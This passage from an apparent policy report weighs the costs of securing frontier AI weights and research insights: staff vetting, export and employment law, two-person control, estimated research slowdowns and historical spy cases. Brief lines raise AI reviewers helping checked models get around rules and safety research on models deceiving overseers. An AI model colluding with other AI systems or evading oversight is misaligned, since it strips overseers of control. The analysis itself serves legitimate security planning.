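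A clearance takes 243 days, two months longer than the six months in which the Task Force wants developers to be able to switch on SL5. A developer that relied on clearances would have to start them before deciding whether to activate SL5. Later hires would also have to wait. If a company hired 300 researchers a year and cleared each one after they joined, about 200 would be waiting at any time. The SL5 draft allows provisional access during its own vetting, with extra controls, which would shorten the wait but give people some access before their vetting is finished.

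The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days from June 2026 to develop partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include help with vetting staff. Even limited help would be valuable, because officials can check intelligence records that no private employer can see. But the memorandum doesn't promise a set number of checks or require any particular company to take part.

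### How much depends on foreign researchers

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That figure includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share who lack US citizenship must be lower. No company-level figures on citizenship are public.

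Many of these researchers have ties to China, the country that American developers worry about most. Just Security also cites a count by MacroPolo, another research group, in which 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. Those authors work all over the world, so the figure can't be applied directly to an American company, but it shows how much of the field a strict rule about China would affect.

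In June 2026, the US government briefly restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for every customer.

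The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so the order wasn't aimed at preventing theft of the weights. But it showed that foreign staff can lose access to their employer's best models within hours. Just Security, citing The Information, adds that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models across the industry, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many employees lost access or how much work they missed, which would have been the best available evidence of what such a ban costs.

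### What employers may ask

A private developer can't decide on its own to hire only citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to prefer citizens over refugees and most permanent residents when hiring or firing, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. People on temporary work visas have less protection. The Civil Rights Act also forbids discrimination by national origin, with an exception for jobs that a statute or presidential order makes subject to national security requirements. A developer that adopted SL5 voluntarily might not be able to use either exception.

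Export law has the opposite effect. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The employer may need a licence for each such employee and must keep them away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Just Security notes exceptions for nationals of some partner countries but no comparable one for nationals of China. For military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

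Export rules and clearance requirements exclude different people. The government generally gives clearances only to citizens, while export law doesn't treat permanent residents as foreign persons. A researcher with a green card could therefore work with controlled technology but be unable to get a clearance.

State law also limits how employers investigate their staff. In California, where most frontier developers are based, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must tell them what it is looking into, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't give a counter-intelligence assessment to the person it concerns. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive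 findings and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override these procedures for a few sensitive jobs.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues doesn't require citizenship. It replaces government clearances with SenL-5, so a foreign researcher could qualify if the company found an adequate way to check them. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether the monitoring they want is feasible under California and Illinois privacy law.

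### Who needs to be cleared?

Brundage argues that requiring clearances for everyone at a frontier developer isn't viable, because too many critical employees aren't citizens. Some could join a nearby competitor or leave the country. He says the cost could then be "potentially infinite", since the security would destroy the advantage it was meant to protect. Just Security makes a similar point and notes that China recruits foreign researchers through state programmes such as Qiming.

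Brundage still accepts strict security, because he thinks almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, including most researchers at the companies that build the models. A developer that keeps the weights behind a narrow interface can reserve the strictest vetting for the few people who could copy them. Just Security also proposes basing vetting on access. Most employees would get only basic checks, people who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would have their foreign contacts reviewed, and those who could move raw weights would undergo something close to a government investigation.

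Suppose half of a developer's 1,000 researchers aren't citizens. Requiring clearances for all of them would shut out 500 people. If the requirement covered only the 20 people whom RAND would let copy the weights at SL3, the developer would have to replace about ten of them. Researchers without direct access might work more slowly, but they would keep their jobs.

For protecting weights, the difficulty of hiring people who can't be cleared is therefore a weak objection to vetting a small group, though a strong one to clearing everybody. Selective vetting does much less to protect algorithmic insights, which a researcher can learn without access to the weights. It also depends on the government treating access to the weights differently from other access to the models. The June order covered any access to the models, so a narrow interface to the weights wouldn't have helped Anthropic's foreign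 staff.

### The odds of a compromised insider

Even a carefully chosen group may contain someone who works for a foreign state. Dean assumes that about 0.5 percent of staff with access to a developer's most sensitive information are compromised, either as spies or through coercion. He based this figure roughly on the number of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project.

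If each person has the same chance *p* of being compromised, independently of everyone else, the chance of at least one compromised person among *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 0.5 percent, the results are as follows.

| People with access | Expected number compromised | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% | 96% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 9% |
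| 20 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% |

The 0.5 percent figure is very uncertain. It corresponds to about five spies in 1,000 people, and a count that small is statistically consistent with a true rate of about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. It also excludes any spies who were never identified. Dean's own estimate rises to 1 percent in 2026 as foreign intelligence services take more interest in AI.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that people are compromised independently. A spy may recruit a friend, or one flaw in the vetting may let in several people. If compromised people always came in pairs, the chance of finding any among 100 would fall from 39 to 22 percent, but any compromise would involve at least two people, which is worse for a two-person rule. Attackers also choose their targets. If a developer cuts access from 200 people to 100 and a foreign service responds by concentrating on those who remain,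 doubling each person's chance of being compromised to 1 percent, the chance of at least one compromised person stays at 63 percent.

Two-person control helps because one compromised person can no longer steal the weights alone. In a group of 100, a thief has a 9 percent chance of having the two insiders he needs, compared with a 39 percent chance of having at least one. To get the same reduction from vetting alone, the developer would have to identify about four out of five compromised people. Vetting also can't identify someone who is loyal when hired but gives in to blackmail two years later, whereas a second person can still refuse to approve the transfer.

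The rule does little for a large group, since 1,000 people would almost certainly include two who are compromised. It also fails if accomplices can choose to work together. Random pairing makes that harder, but if 100 people get a new partner every working day, any two of them will be paired two or three times a year on average. A slow outbound connection makes those pairings less useful to accomplices, because they can't send out all the weights in one shift.

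Two-person control can also fail without a second spy. The partner may be tired or approve a request without understanding it, or a hacker might take over both accounts. Two-person control offers almost no protection for insights, but for weights, a developer would probably gain more from keeping the group small and enforcing the rule than from trying to perfect its vetting.

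## How much would restricted access slow research?

Nobody seems to have measured how much strict security slows an AI developer's research. Protecting both weights and algorithmic insights against top state attackers could plausibly slow it by roughly 10 to 50 percent, but that range comes from assumptions about how researchers spend their time. The best data on restricted access come from wartime patents and laboratory mice, and they don't transfer well to AI.

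### Where the time goes

At a loosely secured developer, a researcher can think of an experiment in the morning and start it in the afternoon. Under strict security, someone may first have to approve the code, the tool or the data transfer. If the researcher has nothing else useful to do in the meantime, a wait of *w* days before an experiment that takes *c* days slows the work by

*w* / (*c* + *w*).

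If each experiment requires a one-day wait for approval, a researcher running one at a time completes 9 percent fewer ten-day experiments and 50 percent fewer one-day experiments. Approvals therefore slow quick, exploratory work the most and hardly affect a training run that lasts months. Most researchers can do other work while they wait, which reduces the loss, but they can't plan around a monitoring system that locks them out by mistake.

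The loss is also smaller if the developer is short of chips rather than people. If enough approved experiments are queued, the chips keep running while researchers wait. But researchers will have designed some of those experiments before seeing the latest results, so they may be less useful.

Researchers would also lose some of their tools, since much popular software might not pass a security review. In-house replacements have fewer users, so their bugs take longer to find.

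Some experiments produce too much data to take out of the weight enclave. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 activations per layer, stored at two bytes each, produces 2 megabytes for every token, or 20 gigabytes for a 10,000-token document. Sending that out over a 1-megabit-per-second link would take nearly two days, compared with a third of a second for the document's text. The researchers could analyse the activations inside the enclave instead, but every new piece of code there needs testing and signing.

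Compartments slow research in a different way. People can't help with problems they don't know about, so each problem gets fewer "eyeballs", as Brundage points out. Teams may also repeat each other's failed experiments, because a developer that wants to protect its insights also has to restrict knowledge of what doesn't work.

Restricted access could slow research by delaying internal news of better methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months. At that pace, a team that learns of every improvement a month late needs roughly 9 percent more computing for the same result. Most teams would lose less, because they make some improvements themselves and read about others in public papers. The loss also doesn't grow by itself, because the team stays one month behind, whereas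 a wait before every experiment adds more lost time each year.

Finally, researchers might not be able to use the newest model as an assistant. The developer can run its own models inside the protected network, but it may not yet trust the newest one with sensitive code. If the newest model would double a team's pace and an older, better-tested one would raise it by only 70 percent, the team would work 15 percent slower with the older one. An assistant that can read every team's work would also defeat the purpose of separating the teams, so each compartment would need its own assistant, without access to what other compartments had learned.

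### Safety research may suffer most

Researchers who want to make models more capable can often test an idea on a small model and scale it up if it works, but safety researchers more often need the strongest model itself. They want to know whether it deceives its overseers, or whether a monitoring system would catch it misbehaving, and no theory is good enough yet to answer these questions from a weaker model. Much of their work involves trying many things on the newest model to see how it responds, which requires the wide access that strict security prevents.

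If security slowed safety research more than other research, the developer would understand each new model less well by the time it was ready to use it. Measuring the delay only in months of lead would miss this harm. It isn't inevitable, because many safety tests only need text, which fits through a slow connection, and a developer could give safety researchers priority for the few places with direct access. RAND's 2024 report would let at most 50 people use the isolated room at SL3, so the effect on safety research depends heavily on who gets those places.

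Even so, if restrictions would slow safety research a lot, that is a reason to design them carefully rather than do without them, because the developer's safety work may have little effect on how a thief uses a stolen model.

### Small costs that add up

Brundage thinks that most individual security measures don't slow a company much, but that introducing all of them at once would be very disruptive. He says a measure would be untenable for a company acting alone, with its closest competitor only a few months behind, if it slowed research or product development by "say, 50%" or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor.

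His two claims are compatible. If ten measures each reduce the developer's pace by 5 percent and their effects multiply, the total slowdown is 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If each reduces it by only 1 percent, the total is about 10 percent. A security team that judges each measure separately could reasonably consider every slowdown minor and still make the company very slow. The effects won't multiply exactly, because a researcher can wait for two approvals at the same time, but small improvements to each measure could still matter a lot.

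### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published five security levels for protecting insights. These restrict people much more than RAND's levels for protecting weights do, because researchers have to carry ideas in their heads. The group expects the first two levels to impose little burden and the third to cause noticeable friction. The fourth and fifth would change how researchers live as well as how they work.

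| | Insight level 4 | Insight level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Soundproofed rooms for the most sensitive topics | Only in approved secure areas |
| Remote work | Only from approved fixed locations | None |
| Travel | Restrictions and advance approval | Some destinations or roles may face a ban |
| Access between teams | Separate encryption for each compartment | One compartment, or closely related set, per person for the most sensitive work |
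| Personal life | Staff report relationships that could expose them to coercion | Staff may have to live on or next to the site |
| Software | No AI coding assistants that run on outside companies' servers | Mathematically verified system software for the most sensitive work |

Level 4 also requires people in sensitive jobs to take holidays and rotate duties, so that a replacement might notice wrongdoing, but each replacement first has to learn the job. Level 5 reserves some insights for people cleared by a single country, or checked in an equivalent way, and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. If this rule covered insights that hundreds of researchers use, it would shut out many of the foreign staff a developer depends on.

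Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate how the levels affect an ordinary request. In their example, Dr Chen, who chooses training data, needs to know how another team's training recipe depends on the mix of data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a version without the sensitive details and sends it through a logged channel.

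At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer of the summary to the researcher. Staff mark it so that they can trace a leak, and they re-encrypt it for her compartment. Anything she writes from it has the same restrictions. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared for the technical content. Two other researchers then write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a physical drive.

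The example doesn't include times, but follow-up questions may be the bigger problem. Dr Chen can ask five in a ten-minute chat. If each exchange took three working days at level 5, five would take three weeks. She might stop asking and make a worse decision about the data. The people writing the summary also don't know her problem well, so they could easily leave out the detail she needs.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that keeping each person in one compartment is particularly hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Their 20 experts disagreed strongly about measures that hurt productivity. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive, but they differed over whether the protection was worth it.

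This panel was better suited to judging threats than to estimating lost research time. Only one participant had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, while most of the others specialised in security or espionage. Their agreement that the slowdown would be large is useful, but they didn't estimate it as a percentage.

### Wartime patents

The best study of forced secrecy, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022), concerns inventions from the Second World War. The US Patent Office ordered applicants to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, including work on radar and synthetic rubber, and lifted almost all of the orders at once in November 1945. Because the orders ended together, the study can compare long and short periods of secrecy. An order delayed a patent filed in 1940 or 1941 by about two and a half years on average, but hardly delayed one filed in 1945.

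Gross measured follow-on work by counting how often later patents cited each invention. Officials had chosen unusually important inventions to keep secret, so a simple comparison with ordinary patents would be misleading. He therefore compared secret patents with others from the same field and year, and looked at how the gap in citations changed as secrecy got shorter.

Among firms outside the government's war research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 stayed secret for less time than those filed in 1940. They were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited and received about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later, then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-on work rather than preventing it for good.

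Firms with many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. It was stronger for small firms and those outside the war programme. Some firms may have kept inventing without filing patents, but Gross thinks large firms would then have reacted more. Some AI researchers might likewise move to work they can publish or discuss, and a developer could lose them for longer than the restrictions last.

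Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to inventions by contractors in the war research programme. These contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted partners, particularly military suppliers. This result is the most encouraging one for a developer considering compartments, since it suggests that controlled sharing can preserve much of the benefit of openness. But the contractors also had the government as a customer, which may explain the result instead.

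Secrecy seems to have worked as officials intended. Technical terms from the secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books from 1945 onwards. Secrecy also kept products off the market. The chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues listed almost none of the new terms from secret patents, compared with about a tenth of those from ordinary patents.

A patent study is weak evidence about the daily pace of work inside one company. The secrecy orders mainly restricted the flow of information between firms, and an inventor could still talk to colleagues who already knew about the invention. Citations are also a crude measure, and patents only began listing them in 1947. Gross couldn't establish the effect on invention as a whole, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before and after the war.

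### Engineered mice

Economists have also studied what happens when restrictions end. In the 1990s, DuPont controlled patents on two techniques for engineering laboratory mice, called Cre-lox and Onco, and imposed strict conditions on academics who wanted to use them. Agreements with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 gave academics free licences and made the mice easy to get.

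*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared citations to 130 papers that introduced these mice with citations to about 2,000 papers on mice the agreements didn't cover. The first column below gives the results. The second reverses them, on the assumption that restricting access would have the opposite effect of opening it.

| Citations compared | Increase with open access | Implied loss from restriction |
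|---|---|---|
| All affected mice | 30% | 23% |
| First three years after a publication lag | 22% | 18% |
| Later years | 43% | 30% |
| Cre-lox mice, hard to get before | 47% | 32% |
| Onco mice, easier to get before | 27% | 21% |

The increase was larger for the mice with tighter restrictions, as one would expect if access caused it. It also grew over time, so a short trial of restricted access at an AI developer could underestimate the long-run loss.

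Most of the new citations came from researchers who hadn't used a particular mouse before, and many of their papers were on new topics. The journal version, *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), also reports that open access didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice. If AI research works similarly, compartments would harm unexpected uses of an idea more than the project it came from. A developer that mainly needs to scale up a method it already understands would lose less than one still looking for its next breakthrough.

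The mouse figures probably overstate the loss to research as a whole. A scientist who couldn't get one mouse could often use another, so some of the 30 percent may be work that moved from one mouse to another rather than new work. The academics also chose their own projects, while a company can assign people to whatever it considers most important. But neither study measures the time researchers would lose every day to approvals, missing tools and unanswered questions. Both studies support the idea that restricting access noticeably reduces follow-on work, though neither gives a percentage that a developer could use.

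### The work stoppages of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI halted internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. Anthropic also reassigned about 150 engineers and paused some training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. These are the most direct recent examples of developers giving up research time for tighter controls.

Neither company seems to have said how much progress it lost. The 150 engineers would cost $75 million a year at the $500,000 per engineer assumed in the cost example, but the work they would otherwise have done probably matters more. The reassignment would have taken 15 percent of Anthropic's comparable engineers and researchers if it had 1,000 of them, or 5 percent if it had 3,000. The loss to research would also depend on whether the reassigned engineers had been doing research.

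Both companies were trying to contain their own models as well as stop thieves, so the delay can't all be attributed to theft prevention. These were also stoppages, like the 2004 shutdown of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, rather than a permanent change in how people worked. A company that stopped completely for a month would lose 8 percent of one year's work, whereas with a permanent 8 percent slowdown it would lose a month's work every year. The stoppages do show that leading developers will accept some delay when the danger seems immediate enough.

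### Would automated research change this?

AI could greatly increase the share of research time lost to security delays, because it speeds up research but not necessarily the approvals. Suppose an experiment takes five days and then waits one day for a person to approve the next step. The team works 17 percent slower than it would without the wait. If AI cuts the experiment to half a day and the approval still takes a day, the slowdown rises to 67 percent, although the team still works much faster than before.

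The slowdown would stay at 17 percent only if approvals also became ten times faster. AI reviewers could approve requests that quickly, and could write the summaries that pass between compartments. But the developer would have to trust the reviewers not to make the same mistakes as the models they check, and not to help those models get around the rules. For some time, it would probably still want people to make the most important decisions.

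In some ways, AI systems that do research suit a secure site better than people do. They don't travel, need housing or talk about their work socially, and they can't take a job with a competitor, though they could be stolen. A developer can start a new copy for each compartment and delete its notes when the work is finished. Automation could therefore remove much of the burden that insight level 5 places on staff, although the separate copies still couldn't learn from each other.

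Automating research will probably increase the slowdown from restricted access at first, when AI does most of the work but people still approve it. The slowdown could fall later if developers learn to trust automated checks. A chip shortage would reduce the slowdown in either period, because experiments would often have to wait for computing power anyway.

### A rough range

There is no range based on measurements, so the next table only shows what some fairly ordinary assumptions would add up to for a developer that protects both weights and insights at the top levels. It excludes the effect of fully automated research.

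| Source of delay | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approvals | 3% | 10% |
| Missing or worse tools | 3% | 10% |
| Limits on exporting data | 1% | 5% |
| Less contact between teams, and repeated work | 5% | 20% |
| Older or isolated AI assistants | 2% | 15% |
| Combined | 13% | 48% |

The high figure for approvals corresponds to one lost day for every nine days of work, and the low figure to about one in 32. The mouse study weakly supports the high figure for contact between teams, because it implies a similar loss. No data support the other rows. The combined figures are the product of the remaining pace in each row, so they would be too high if the delays overlap and too low if researchers quit.

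Less contact between teams has the largest effect in this example. Without that row, the combined range would be 9 to 35 percent. A developer that protected only its weights would probably lose less than that, because it would also need fewer approvals and tool bans.

Developers could replace these guesses with measurements fairly cheaply. A developer could put a few teams on an isolated network for six months and compare the number of useful experiments they finish with the number finished by similar teams outside it. Anthropic could publish a figure like this from its own study of isolated networks without revealing anything useful to a thief.

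## What did earlier security programmes cost, and did they stop state spies?

Earlier security programmes were bad at keeping ideas and documents from state spies, but much better at guarding small objects that few people handled. Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project, one of the most secret projects of the Second World War, and probably saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building its own. Nobody is known to have stolen an American nuclear warhead. The cost of these programmes is mostly unknown, because hardly anyone kept separate accounts of security spending or of the cost of the work that security delayed.

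| Case | Cost of security | Effect on the work | What got out | Time the thief gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | No separate figure | Some delay, size disputed | Detailed bomb design | Usually put at 1–2 years |
| US weapons laboratories, 1999–2006 | $121–370 million for the 2004 shutdown | Months of delay, mostly made up | Some warhead information | Unknown |
| F-35 fighter | Unknown | Unknown | Terabytes of design data | Unknown |
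| National Security Agency | Secret | Unknown | Documents and hacking tools | Tools usable at once |
| Nuclear warheads | Billions of dollars | Apparently tolerable | No known theft | None |
| Root encryption keys | Unknown | Small | No known theft of a major key | None known |

### Groves's compartments

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project from 1942, wanted each person to know only what their own task required. Visitors to the project's secret towns needed a pass and a reason to be there, and billboards reminded workers to keep quiet. The project spent about $1.8 billion in its last three years, but there seems to be no figure for security alone.

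Scientists were used to talking freely and resented the compartments, as the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had campaigned for secrecy in 1939, complained that compartments had delayed the bomb because people who each held part of an answer couldn't put the parts together. Groves claimed that compartments made his people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Both claims are hard to test because the project ran only once.

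A better-documented delay dates from before Groves took over. In July 1941 British scientists finished a secret report on how to build a uranium bomb, and their government sent a copy to the United States. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the head of the American programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists. They had gone two years without realising that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, and learned it from the British. A Soviet spy sent Moscow a summary of the report in September 1941, so Soviet intelligence had it at about the same time as the American scientists, and perhaps slightly earlier. Poor management was as much to blame as secrecy, but secrecy made the mistake harder to notice.

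*Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) points out that Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, still went from almost nothing to working weapons in less than three years. That speed rules out a crippling slowdown from compartments, but not a moderate one. If compartments had reduced the pace by 20 percent for three years, the project would have lost about seven months, and historians would have no obvious way to tell.

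Los Alamos was also partly exempt. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings where scientists could discuss each other's problems, while the laboratory stayed closed to outsiders. This is probably the most useful precedent for an AI developer that wants its researchers to keep talking to each other. But it also let a spy inside the laboratory learn about more than his own job.

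### The spies he missed

Groves's security officers listened to phone calls and opened letters but never caught a spy at Los Alamos (Wellerstein, 2015, *Why spy?*). At least four spies worked there, and another, George Koval, worked at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

| Spy | Job | What he passed on | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist with the British team | Very detailed account of the plutonium bomb | 1950 |
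| David Greenglass | Machinist | Details of the explosive lenses and the initiator | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist | Description of the plutonium bomb, methods of purifying plutonium | 1990s |
| George Koval | Radiation officer | Details of the initiator, possibly more | 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician | Reportedly the "formula" for the bomb | 2019 |

Stricter compartments inside Los Alamos might not have helped much. Fuchs and Hall worked on the plutonium bomb, so they learned a good part of what they passed on through their own work. Koval checked radiation levels, which took him into many parts of the plant. Any secure site has people whose work takes them into several compartments.

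By one Soviet estimate, the spies supplied about 10,000 typed pages. Ord thinks that key ideas reached Moscow two months to two years after the breakthrough, and that a company today would probably struggle to do better than a wartime military project. He also gives the main objection, that only the Soviet Union had this much success. It had built large spy networks before the war, and many of its recruits were communists who spied out of conviction and often refused money. It was also an American ally at the time. An intelligence service without those advantages might get less.

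### How much time did the Soviet Union save?

Ord reports that spying is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet bomb programme one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes chose two, mainly because spies told Soviet scientists in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, which they would otherwise have learned in August 1945 from a report the US government published on its own project. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists also cited an estimate of about two years, without saying whose it was. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, was less definite. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gives his view as "months or even years".

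The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. If spying saved the Soviets one to two years, the American lead would have been five to six years without it, so spying cut that lead by between a fifth and a third.

That is a large loss, but the Soviet Union had most of the design by 1945 and still needed four years to build a bomb. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) explains the delay. In August 1945 Soviet officials didn't know where they would get enough uranium. Engineers had to close their first plutonium reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. By then the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them in mining and prospecting. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had originally promised a bomb in 1947.

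Kurchatov also thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide, which a Soviet team found hidden in a German town, had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. If he was right, that one find may have saved about as much time as the low estimate for all the spying.

The Soviet Union was also slow to use what it stole. Its intelligence chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected that his British sources were feeding him false information, and with the German army approaching Moscow, nobody acted on the 1941 report. Kurchatov first saw it about a year later. He couldn't tell most of his scientists where his information came from, so they repeated the work. Wellerstein thinks this makes it quite difficult to say how much time the spies saved. He adds that most of the work of making a bomb is producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, and the Soviets largely had to work out how to do that themselves.

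Stolen ideas can also be wrong. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union an American concept for a hydrogen bomb that turned out not to work. Soviet leaders showed it to one team but kept it from another, which included the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov came up with a different design, and the Soviet Union tested his first, in 1953.

Secrecy sometimes revealed information too. Ord describes how Soviet physicists guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because the names of leading scientists had disappeared from the journals. After the war, American officials removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the second edition of their public report. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised the problem must be important.

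Groves didn't expect secrecy to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union forever. Wellerstein says that Groves and other better-informed generals wanted to make a rival's project slower and more expensive. By that standard, Groves's security partly succeeded. It may have kept some information from the Soviets and apparently kept nearly everything from Germany and Japan, though neither seems to have tried very hard to get it.

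### The weapons laboratories after the Cold War

In 1999 a congressional committee claimed that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads. US intelligence agencies thought spying had probably sped up China's weapons work, but couldn't say how much China had learned from spies and how much from published sources or its own research. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, with 59 counts of mishandling secrets, but never with giving anything to China. He was held in solitary confinement for about nine months. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him.

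The government responded with lie-detector tests for some staff, limits on foreign visitors and a new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), to run the laboratories. A review in 2000 by two former members of Congress, Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, found that the scandals had badly hurt morale and productivity at Los Alamos. There doesn't seem to be a figure for the lost work, or for what China gained.

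In July 2004 the director of Los Alamos suspended all but critical work, after staff reported two classified disks missing and a laser partly blinded a student. SecurityInfoWatch reported in 2005 that the disks had never existed. Low-risk work made up 341 of the laboratory's 384 activities, and nearly all of it resumed within about a month. Most of the riskiest activities didn't resume until between October and February 2005.

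GAO's *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) gives two estimates of the stand-down's cost, $121 million from the laboratory and an upper limit of $370 million from NNSA. GAO concluded that neither was accurate, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how people spent their time. The estimates are between 5 and 17 percent of the laboratory's annual budget of roughly $2.2 billion.

The two figures differ so much mainly because the laboratory and NNSA counted partly idle teams differently. In GAO's example, a team costs $10,000 a day and has resumed all but the riskiest tenth of its work. The laboratory would count $1,000 a day as lost, while NNSA would count the full $10,000. NNSA asked the laboratory to reconstruct its time records, but the laboratory replied that this would take 16,000 hours, cost $1.6 million and probably be no more accurate. An AI developer that wants to know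 the cost of its security restrictions would have to start recording time before they begin.

Managers told GAO that almost all programmes had made up the delay by the end of September 2005, and that the nuclear weapons programme had moved only one major delivery date. Some teams did so by leaving less time to study test results or fix a design that failed. A company in a race could catch up the same way, but at extra risk to its product or its safety testing.

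The shutdown left fewer things to steal. Los Alamos reduced its classified disks and drives from about 35,000 to 20,000 and moved them into 20 libraries with specialist staff. Even so, GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) reports that a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from the laboratory in 2006. Police found it by chance while searching her home in a drug case.

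### Fighter designs

The builders of the F-35 fighter had to share parts of its design with well over a thousand suppliers. In 2009 the American press reported that intruders, probably from China, had copied several terabytes of data about the aircraft. They apparently didn't reach the most sensitive files, which were on computers with no internet connection. In 2016 a hacker took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 and other military equipment from a small Australian subcontractor where one person ran the computers.

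It is hard to say how much time China gained. Its J-35 looks a lot like the F-35, but the prototype first flew in 2012 with Russian engines because Chinese manufacturers couldn't yet make good enough ones. Engineers who steal a fighter design still have to learn how to make the materials and the engine, whereas stolen model weights run on any suitable chips, so the F-35 is a poor guide to what a thief would gain from them. The theft is more useful as evidence of how hard weights are to protect, since it shows that spies can copy terabytes of data if the owner doesn't limit what leaves.

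### The National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computers, presumably knows as much about computer security as anyone. It still lost a great deal of material, mostly through insiders. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists a large collection of its documents. In 2016 the FBI arrested another contractor, Harold Martin, who had been taking secret material home for about 20 years. Agents seized around 50 terabytes of data from him but didn't say how much of it was secret. There is no public evidence that he gave it to anyone.

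Also in 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. The group released one of the most powerful tools about a month before North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, a May 2017 attack that hit computers in around 150 countries. These tools are one of the closest precedents for stolen weights because they worked as soon as someone had the files.

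After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA announced a two-person rule for its system administrators and said it would cut their number by 90 percent. A Pentagon review in 2016 found that the agency hadn't fully carried out its planned improvements. The NSA doesn't publish what it spends to protect its own secrets or how much the new rules slowed its staff.

The agency's record seems to support the pessimists, but the agency has a lot to protect. Thousands of people need its documents, and operators have to send its hacking tools outside the agency's own systems every time they use them.

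### What the government pays for secrecy

The last official estimate of what the United States spends on classified information appears to be for the 2017 fiscal year. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President* (2018) puts it at $18.39 billion for the government and $1.49 billion for its contractors. Protecting computer systems cost the most, at $6.59 billion, followed by management and planning, at $5.45 billion. Guarding buildings cost $2.63 billion and vetting staff $2.14 billion.

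The office complained that nobody could audit or reconstruct the agencies' figures, and said in its next report that reforming its data collection would take several years. The total had roughly doubled since 2008, when government and industry together spent $9.85 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Costs* (2009). Inflation accounts for some of the increase, and changes in what the agencies counted may also have contributed.

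These spending figures don't include the cost of work slowed down by secrecy. The money is also spread across a very large amount of material. Officials made about 49 million classification decisions in 2017, and the office's inspectors found a 63 percent error rate in how documents were marked. Security for the one-gigawatt AI campus in the earlier example would cost $0.4 billion to $1.9 billion a year, or about 2 to 10 percent of what the government spends on classification. The campus would spend this large sum on protecting only a few files, which is partly why its security might work better.

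### What nobody seems to have stolen

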